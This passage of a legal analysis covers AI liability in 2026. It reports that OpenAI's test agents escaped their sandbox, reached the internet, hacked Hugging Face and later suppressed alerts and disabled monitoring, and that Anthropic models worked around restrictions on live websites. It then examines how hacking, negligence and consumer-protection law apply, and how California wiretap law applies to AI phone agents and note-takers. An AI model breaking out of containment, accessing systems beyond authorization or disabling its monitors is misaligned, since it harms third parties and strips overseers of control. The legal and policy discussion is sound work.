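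The more recent *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) has the same limitation. The court allowed a CFAA claim to proceed over a remote software update that damaged a car. Porsche sent the update intentionally, although it did not mean to cause the damage.

A hacking claim against OpenAI could depend on what its staff knew. One complaint alleges that agents reached the internet by May 26 and took control of the internal software service on June 26. OpenAI allegedly took the service offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later. If employees knew by then that agents could get online, a court might find willful blindness, which treats people who strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. If they saw only an outage, they may just have been careless. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI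 "ignored or missed" signs of the escape, which leaves both possibilities open.

### Negligence and the employer's rule

A plaintiff can prove negligence without proving intent, by showing that the company owed it reasonable care, did not take that care, and so caused a foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that civil suits over AI agents would most likely be negligence claims, and that more frequent break-ins would make the next one easier to call foreseeable. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit security flaws and had removed safeguards, so the danger was not remote even in July.

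How much care is reasonable depends on how much harm a break-in could do. In an invented example, better isolation costs a laboratory $2 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%. If a typical break-in does $5 million of harm, the isolation prevents an expected $450,000 of harm, so a court might not require it. If a break-in could disable a hospital network and do $500 million of harm, the same isolation prevents an expected $45 million. A judge who considered only the modest damage to Hugging Face could therefore require too little care.

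A victim may also struggle to recover its costs. Courts in California and many other states generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as staff time, unless the defendant also injured someone or damaged property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its systems, but an organization whose data they only copied would find that harder to argue.

Jack Nelson, a software company's security chief, told Tucker that a developer might resemble a tiger owner who fails to lock the cage. Tiger owners are usually liable even if they did lock the cage, so the law is stricter than he implied. A court could extend that rule to tests of hacking ability by calling the tests abnormally dangerous, but this would be a large step without a precedent.

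Another old rule makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. An employee who broke into another company to finish an assignment might well make the employer liable, and the agents were likewise trying to finish a task that OpenAI had set. But the rule applies to people, and an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Describing Perplexity's assistant as a tool helped that company, and the same description would help OpenAI here.

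If courts applied the employer's rule anyway, a laboratory would pay for every harmful break-in, including those that reasonable care would not have prevented. It would have a reason to run fewer dangerous tests as well as to run them more carefully. A laboratory can prevent this harm far more easily than DuPont could prevent implant injuries, so liability should be more likely to improve safety here.

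### A lawsuit from someone the agents did not hack

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records to researchers and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face on September 29, 2026, in a California state court in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that break other laws. LASST says OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, which Amazon also invoked against Perplexity.

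The word "causes" in that law avoids some of the argument about who entered Hugging Face, but "knowingly" raises the same problem as "intentionally" in the CFAA. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, other organizations and the public about the attack. In 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury, as long as the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit.

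LASST wants court orders and attorneys' fees, not damages. One proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It might not have stopped the July attack, since OpenAI denies that it intended the access. An order to isolate test systems, or to stop a test when an agent gets out, would be more useful. The court might be able to require these measures under LASST's broader request for an order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm.

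OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." No court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

LASST relies on a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. When a plaintiff claims that AI caused it harm, the law bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." OpenAI therefore can't win simply by blaming its agents, but LASST still has to prove that the company knew what they were doing. The law will probably help more in a negligence case, where a company might otherwise argue that an agent's independent decision broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm.

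### Regulators turn to consumer protection

Government lawyers can avoid having to prove that a company intended to hack anyone by suing it for misleading the public about its safety practices. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing and close monitoring but did not follow its own policies. The state also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, an old legal claim for interfering with rights that a community shares.

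The state is asking for an order to stop the alleged practices, for any profits from them, and for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement as one violation for each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion. As with robocalls, the size of the penalties could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the harm.

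OpenAI's spokesperson said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Florida's attorney general has separately asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

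The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The commission generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can obtain an order that requires specific safeguards and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

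Deception claims encourage companies to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them, because a laboratory that publishes no testing policy is harder to accuse of deception. Claims of unfair practices or public nuisance do not depend on a promise, so they are more likely to protect third parties such as Hugging Face, but judges have less guidance on what these standards require of an AI laboratory.

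Congress could settle the matter more directly. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Congress could also amend the CFAA, but Bailey told Johnson that this might not help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A new offense of recklessly causing unauthorized access would cover AI agents without naming them, but it could also expose ordinary programmers to prosecution for a badly tested script unless Congress limited it to serious risks.

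### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI published its findings on August 26 and promised more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access, more monitoring and regular automated security tests. It also concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe, so it had left out protections it already knew how to build. A laboratory can keep its results accurate by letting a model attempt any attack inside a sandbox, while a separate monitor cuts the connection if the model gets out.

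Anthropic temporarily paused some AI training in the summer (Kahn, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). In October it went further than OpenAI and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) announced the suspension after Anthropic found that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, often by working around a restriction. The suspension protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because many customers will use the models online.

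These designs are safer in that they contain agents better, but the law probably wasn't the main reason for the first of them. OpenAI announced its plan a month before LASST sued and before California sent its subpoena, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. Law firms were warning clients about the CFAA by early August, so lawyers may have had some influence, but the companies had other reasons to act. The hack had become a public relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions, according to the headline of an August 7 Fortune story (Forlini 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). OpenAI was also seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model. Containment also keeps tests useful, because a test can't measure a model's ability if the model can steal the answers.

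Legal pressure is harder to rule out in Anthropic's case, because the company suspended internet access on October 9, after the LASST suit and news of the federal investigation. However, its own findings would have been reason enough for the suspension.

It is too early to say whether intrusions have become rarer. The number of reported cases rose after July partly because the companies began looking for them. New problems have also appeared. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

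### The cost of looking

If liability depends on what a company knew, searching its records for past break-ins by its AI agents is a legal risk. The search may reveal a problem the company can fix, but the company will then have a harder time claiming that it didn't expect the next break-in.

Suppose a laboratory faces a 10% chance of another intrusion and would owe $100 million in damages if a court held the laboratory liable for it. Searching past tests would cut that chance to 4%. The table compares a rule that requires proof of knowledge with a negligence rule based on what a careful company would have discovered. All the figures are invented.

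| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another intrusion | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of liability if the court requires knowledge | 5% | 50% |
| Expected damages under that rule | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Chance of liability under negligence | 50% | 50% |
| Expected damages under that rule | $5 million | $2 million |

The search prevents more than half of the intrusions, but it quadruples the company's expected damages under the knowledge rule. Under a negligence rule, it saves the company $3 million. The willful blindness doctrine reduces the advantage of not searching, but only if the plaintiff can prove that the company suspected something and deliberately avoided finding out.

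Written records involve a similar risk. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a careful risk analysis can be a good defense against a charge of recklessness. But if the analysis correctly predicts the break-in, the plaintiff will use it to prove that the company knew.

The events of 2026 offer some evidence against this worry. Anthropic searched its records and told the victims what it found, although most of them had noticed nothing. Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions too. But nobody knows how many companies chose not to look. OpenAI's experience may also discourage companies from being candid with regulators, because Bonta's office used OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents in the opening pages of its complaint.

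Companies also have little legal duty to report such break-ins. California's law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. According to KQED, the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack and expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

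Legislators could require AI laboratories to report intrusions and bar plaintiffs from using a prompt report as proof of what the laboratory knew, while leaving the laboratory liable in negligence for the harm. Laboratories would then gain less by not looking for intrusions, and victims like the three organizations that Claude entered could still seek compensation. American pilots have a similar protection. They can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they promptly report it to a confidential program run by NASA, although the program does not cover deliberate violations or crimes.

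## Wiretap law and AI systems that listen to conversations

When an AI agent answers a restaurant's phone or takes notes in a meeting, someone has chosen to use it, but the other people in the conversation may not know that an outside company is listening. Some of them have sued in California under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a wiretap law from 1967. Judges disagree about whether these claims require that the company used the conversation for its own purposes, or only that it could have.

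### A law against secret listeners

Before the California Invasion of Privacy Act, one person in a telephone conversation could lawfully record it without telling the other. The act required everyone's consent. Judge Jay Bybee recounts this history in a separate opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc.* (2025). The speaker of the state assembly was worried about "tiny devices" for bugging people, and wanted anyone who was bugged to be able to sue.

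Section 631 of the act forbids tapping a telegraph or telephone wire, reading or trying to learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, and using information obtained in either way. It also covers anyone who helps, so a restaurant can be liable for hiring the company that listens. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

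An injured person can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater, without having to prove any loss. If a company earned a hypothetical 25 cents for handling a pizza order, the $5,000 in damages for one call would equal its income from 20,000 orders.

The ban on tapping specifies a particular mechanism, as the autodialer definition does. The ban on reading covers "any message, report, or communication," which is closer to the broad wording of the Victorian telegraph acts. In a 2022 decision that does not bind later courts, the Ninth Circuit wrote that section 631 applies to internet communications. Judge Bybee would not extend the ban on tapping that far. California's legislature updated the act for cordless and cellular phones but never changed the tapping clause, and he wrote that changing it was not the judges' job.

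An AI phone agent fits the old text better than a chatbot does, because the caller is using a telephone. In June 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the Ninth Circuit to limit the whole act to telephone communications. The case concerns website tracking, and the Chamber's *Drummer v. CoStar Group, Inc* (2026) lists it as pending. If the court agreed, chatbots and some meeting note-takers might fall outside the act, but phone agents probably would not.

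### A tape recorder or a friend on the line

In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a California appeals court ruled for a man who had taped his own phone call and played the tape to others, because a person cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against someone who had secretly listened to a man's call with his ex-wife at her request. The court objected to an "unannounced second auditor, whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device." An AI company therefore can't avoid liability under the act simply because no human heard the call.

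A vendor's software works for one party to the conversation, as a tape recorder does, but it also sends the conversation to someone else, which makes it resemble a friend listening on the line. Trial courts have disagreed about which comparison to follow.

*Graham v. Noom* (2021) concerned software from FullStory that recorded what visitors typed and clicked on Noom's website. The judge treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, like a tape recorder, because nobody alleged that FullStory had used the data itself. Under this use test, a vendor becomes an eavesdropper only if it uses the conversation for its own purposes.

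The rival test comes from the Northern District of California's *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC*. Florentino Javier visited an insurance website that recorded visitors' keystrokes and clicks with TrustedForm, a program from ActiveProspect. TrustedForm helps telemarketers defend themselves under one old statute by proving that a person agreed to receive calls, but Javier sued over the recording under a different old statute.

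The Ninth Circuit had revived Javier's suit in 2022 because he had not validly consented before the recording began. According to the National Law Review, the court did not decide whether ActiveProspect was an extension of the website. In January 2023, trial judge Charles Breyer held that a vendor is a third party if it is capable of using the data for its own benefit, whether or not it does. He reasoned that a separate clause of the act already punishes the use of intercepted information, and that this clause would add little if the ban on reading also required use. He also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not considered what the listener planned to do with the information.

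A few weeks earlier, another judge of the same federal court had reached the opposite result about the same software, dismissing a suit because the plaintiff had not alleged that ActiveProspect used her information (The Dame, 2022, *Hope After Javier*).

Breyer's reading fits the text better, since a secret listener invades a caller's privacy even if he never repeats what he hears. But it is hard to apply to modern software, because almost any company that stores recordings on its own servers could reuse them. The maker of a tape recorder couldn't, because it never receives the tape.

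The new test did not help Javier. Breyer dismissed his complaint in the same order and an amended version in June 2023 because Javier had sued too late, according to Law360's *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC et al*. As of early December 2026, neither the Ninth Circuit nor a California appeals court appears to have chosen between the two tests in a binding decision.

### From call centers to pizza orders

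*Ambriz v. Google* concerns Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which businesses use to record customer service calls and assist the workers who answer them. A federal judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in June 2024 because the California Invasion of Privacy Act exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google was working for Verizon. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and in February 2025 the judge adopted the capability test and let the case continue. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that under this test it did not matter whether Google had actually exploited the calls. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026), the judge relied on contract terms that reserved rights to use the data.

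Google has since asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint. It filed its last brief in September 2026, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December.

In the Northern District of California's *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an AI agent took the whole order, whereas *Ambriz* involved calls with a human worker on the line. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and heard an automated voice thank her for calling Domino's. She gave it her name, address and credit card number. The voice was ConverseNow's software, which served more than a thousand restaurants and handled millions of conversations a month.

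ConverseNow argued that it could not have intercepted the call because Taylor was speaking to it. Judge Susan Illston rejected the argument in August 2025 because Taylor had called Domino's and believed she was talking to Domino's. The judge adopted the capability test, but Taylor had also alleged actual use. ConverseNow said on its website that its "self-learning system evolves even faster every day" by processing live conversations.

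The company also argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms." Illston answered that Taylor had also shared financial information, which was enough for a claim under section 632 at that stage.

Her ruling leaves unclear who the other party was, since no Domino's employee needed to be on the line. A year later the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent as a tool of the person using it, and by the same reasoning ConverseNow's agent could be a tool of Domino's. But the Ninth Circuit's decision concerned entry into a computer. Receiving the contents of a conversation is much closer to what the wiretap act forbids.

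No court will decide the question in Taylor's case because ConverseNow agreed in June 2026 to settle it, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026).

### Note-takers in meetings

Otter.ai makes a note-taker that joins video meetings and transcribes them. Participants in such meetings sued the company in August 2025, alleging that the note-taker records without everyone's consent, creates voiceprints to recognize speakers in later meetings, and sends the recordings to Otter's servers, where the company uses them to train its AI models. Otter tells customers in its privacy policy to get consent from the other participants, who may never see the policy.

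The policy also made it hard to learn how long Otter keeps conversations. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out that one clause allowed Otter to keep data as long as its purposes required. A separate passage listed AI training as one of those purposes, and training has no obvious end date.

In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretap claims proceed. She found it plausible that Otter had kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). That allegation would satisfy either test. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to try again.

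Otter's note-taker appears in the meeting as a participant, but its competitor Granola captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers, so nothing appears on the other participants' screens. A suit filed in July 2026 alleges that Granola advertises this as an advantage. Bleicher and Landis (2026) write in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that Granola can post a message in the chat or put a watermark on the video, but only if the customer turns these features on.

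The Otter and Granola suits also rely on the federal Wiretap Act, which usually requires only one participant's consent. The customer's consent would therefore protect the vendor unless the vendor recorded the meeting to commit another crime or civil wrong. The plaintiffs suing Granola argue that violating California's law is such a wrong. That argument may fail, because the other wrong must be independent of the recording.

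### Getting past dismissal and winning

The capability test determines only whether a vendor counts as an outsider. To win under the ban on reading, a plaintiff must also prove that the vendor read the message, or tried to, while it was in transit.

Salesforce ran the chat window on the website of Converse, the shoe company. It encrypted the messages and stored them behind a password, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Converse's Win in CIPA Chat Case*. Nora Gutierrez sued Converse, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company in July 2025 because her evidence showed, at best, that Salesforce could have read her messages, not that it did. The decision is not binding precedent.

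Even judges who accept the capability test have ruled for vendors at this stage. In April 2025 Breyer gave judgment to ActiveProspect in another suit over TrustedForm. According to Mayer Brown (2025), he found that any access to the communications did not occur in transit. Five months earlier Illston had ruled for Jornaya, which also recorded visits to a telemarketer's website. Jornaya kept the data as hashes, scrambled strings that stand in for the original text, and the plaintiff could not show that Jornaya had learned the contents, as Bloomberg Law's *DDR Media, Jornaya Beat Wiretap Suit Over ‘Hashed’ Website Data* (2024) reports. Hashing may not keep a phone number secret, however, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match unless the company mixes in secret data first.

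This defense will be harder to use for AI phone agents. A chat system can deliver an encrypted message without interpreting it, but ConverseNow's software must work out during the call that the customer wants a large pizza. A court could still decide that software does not "learn" anything in the legal sense, though the reference to a "mechanical device" in *Ribas* suggests otherwise.

### How each test affects design

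The two tests give vendors different reasons to change their products. The table assumes that callers have not consented.

| Design | Risk under the use test | Risk under the capability test |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor trains its AI on calls | High | High |
| The vendor keeps calls but promises not to train on them | Low | Probably high |
| The vendor deletes each call when it ends | Low | Lower, but the vendor could have copied the data during the call |
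| The software runs on the customer's own equipment and sends the vendor nothing | Low | Low |

Suppose training on calls is worth $2 million a year to a vendor, again an invented figure. If the vendor stops training, it loses that money but has a good defense under the use test. Under the capability test, it may still count as an eavesdropper after stopping. It then has little reason to stop unless it is also willing to delete the calls or never receive them, though stopping would avoid an extra claim for using what it heard.

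The capability test can therefore produce the safer design, but only if vendors can work without receiving or keeping call data. Data that a vendor never receives cannot leak from its servers, and new management cannot undo this protection as easily as it could break a promise. But a powerful voice model may not run on a pizzeria's computer, and a vendor that deletes every call cannot investigate why its agent sent an order to the wrong address.

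Courts have also not settled what would make a vendor incapable of using the data for its own purposes. The contract terms in *Ambriz* counted against Google because they reserved rights over the data. A contract that gave up those rights might count in a vendor's favor, or a court might require a technical barrier.

Capturing sound on the user's computer does not by itself prevent a wiretap claim. Granola captures sound this way, but the complaint against it alleges that it also uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models by default under some subscription plans. The customer can opt out, but other people in the meeting cannot unless they have their own accounts.

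A note-taker that actually kept everything on the user's laptop would protect the vendor much better than it would protect the other participants, who still would not know about the recording. The user could be liable for it under section 632, so the design, like that of Perplexity's browser, would move legal risk from the company to its customer.

### Notice before the call

Consent defeats a claim under either test, and it costs less than rebuilding the software. The clearest documented practice in these cases relies on consent. Google says it "strictly requires" its business customers to tell callers about third-party recording, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). It is unclear whether Google adopted the requirement because of the lawsuits. There is little public evidence that the suits have led these vendors to process calls on their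 customers' equipment or delete the calls automatically.

A vague notice may not be enough. A woman who called a Chipotle was told the call "will be recorded," but she alleges in her suit against the voice-agent company SoundHound that she was not told an outside company would keep her words to improve its AI. A fuller notice would have named SoundHound and mentioned training before she gave her card number, so that she could order another way.

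Many callers will stay on the line even after being told that an AI system is listening. Supporters of weaker consent rules argue that people who face too many consent requests agree to all of them. Notice gives more real choice to someone buying a burrito than to a patient who has to reach a doctor's office.

The lawsuits also give companies a reason to say less publicly about how they train their systems. Plain descriptions help customers, but plaintiffs can use them as evidence. The plaintiff suing SoundHound quotes its privacy policy, and Taylor quoted ConverseNow's website. In a different case, a judge rejected allegations about a chat company's use of transcripts as too "generalized and vague."

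### Nuisance suits and the 2026 amendment

Bybee suspected that plaintiffs chose the 1967 act for the money. A newer California privacy law allows $750 per violation for some data breaches. A class of 10,000 people could seek $7.5 million under that law and $50 million under the 1967 act.

Businesses asked the California legislature for relief. *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports claims by the bill's sponsor, a business coalition. The coalition said that lawsuits had grown from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months, with settlement demands from $20,000 to $5 billion. It cited a Los Angeles lawyer who had targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento on behalf of another lawyer, neither of whom had ever been a customer.

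The original bill would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the act. It borrowed a definition of business purposes that includes improving a company's own service, so the exemption might have covered an AI vendor that trained on calls. The committee thought the exemption could protect highly offensive intrusions, and the bill's author agreed to narrow it.

The version of California's SB 690 that the governor signed on September 30, 2026 stops only private suits over "pen registers" on websites and apps. A pen register records whom someone contacts, not what they say. GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) reproduces a clause that applies the change to pending suits filed within the previous two years. The attorney general can still sue. Claims under sections 631 and 632 also remain, including those over chatbots, according to Nixon Peabody's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* (2026).

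That distinction was sensible, because the committee found that most of the abusive suits used the pen-register rule. The plumbers' experience is therefore weak evidence about the claims against Otter or ConverseNow. But the legislature did not choose between the use and capability tests, so vendors still don't know which design will protect them.

Settlements can be large even when a defendant admits nothing. The Los Angeles Times agreed to pay $3.85 million over trackers on its website and apps, according to Spencer Fane's *CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits*. Statutory damages for only 770 violations would reach that amount, which helps explain why a company with a decent defense might still settle.

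Federal courts filter out some weak claims by requiring a concrete injury. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini features in Gmail because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. Lee, however, accepted that recording and keeping a private conversation could be an injury. Plaintiffs can also sue in state court, where the injury requirement can be looser. Bleicher and Landis think the plaintiff suing SoundHound left out federal claims for that reason.

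### Firms that run their own models

In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot be liable under section 631 for eavesdropping on its own conversation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*. The defendant was Papa John's, which had used FullStory's software on its website.

This favors companies large enough to build their own AI. If Domino's ran a voice agent on its own servers, it would be a party to each call and could train on the orders without becoming an eavesdropper under that section. An independent pizzeria would have to hire a vendor like ConverseNow and accept the legal risk of using an outsider, even though callers' card numbers may be no safer with a pizza chain than with a software company.

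Companies that offer chatbots directly to the public may have the same advantage. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is communicating with OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI has a stronger claim than Otter to be a party to the conversation. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, writes that the Otter ruling offers both clues and complications for the suits over ChatGPT and Grok.

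The advantage has limits. Google, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division have had to defend wiretap claims over software they supplied to other businesses, so size does not protect a vendor from such claims. Section 632 also applies to the parties to a conversation, so a pizza chain needs a caller's consent to record a confidential call, even if no other company hears it.
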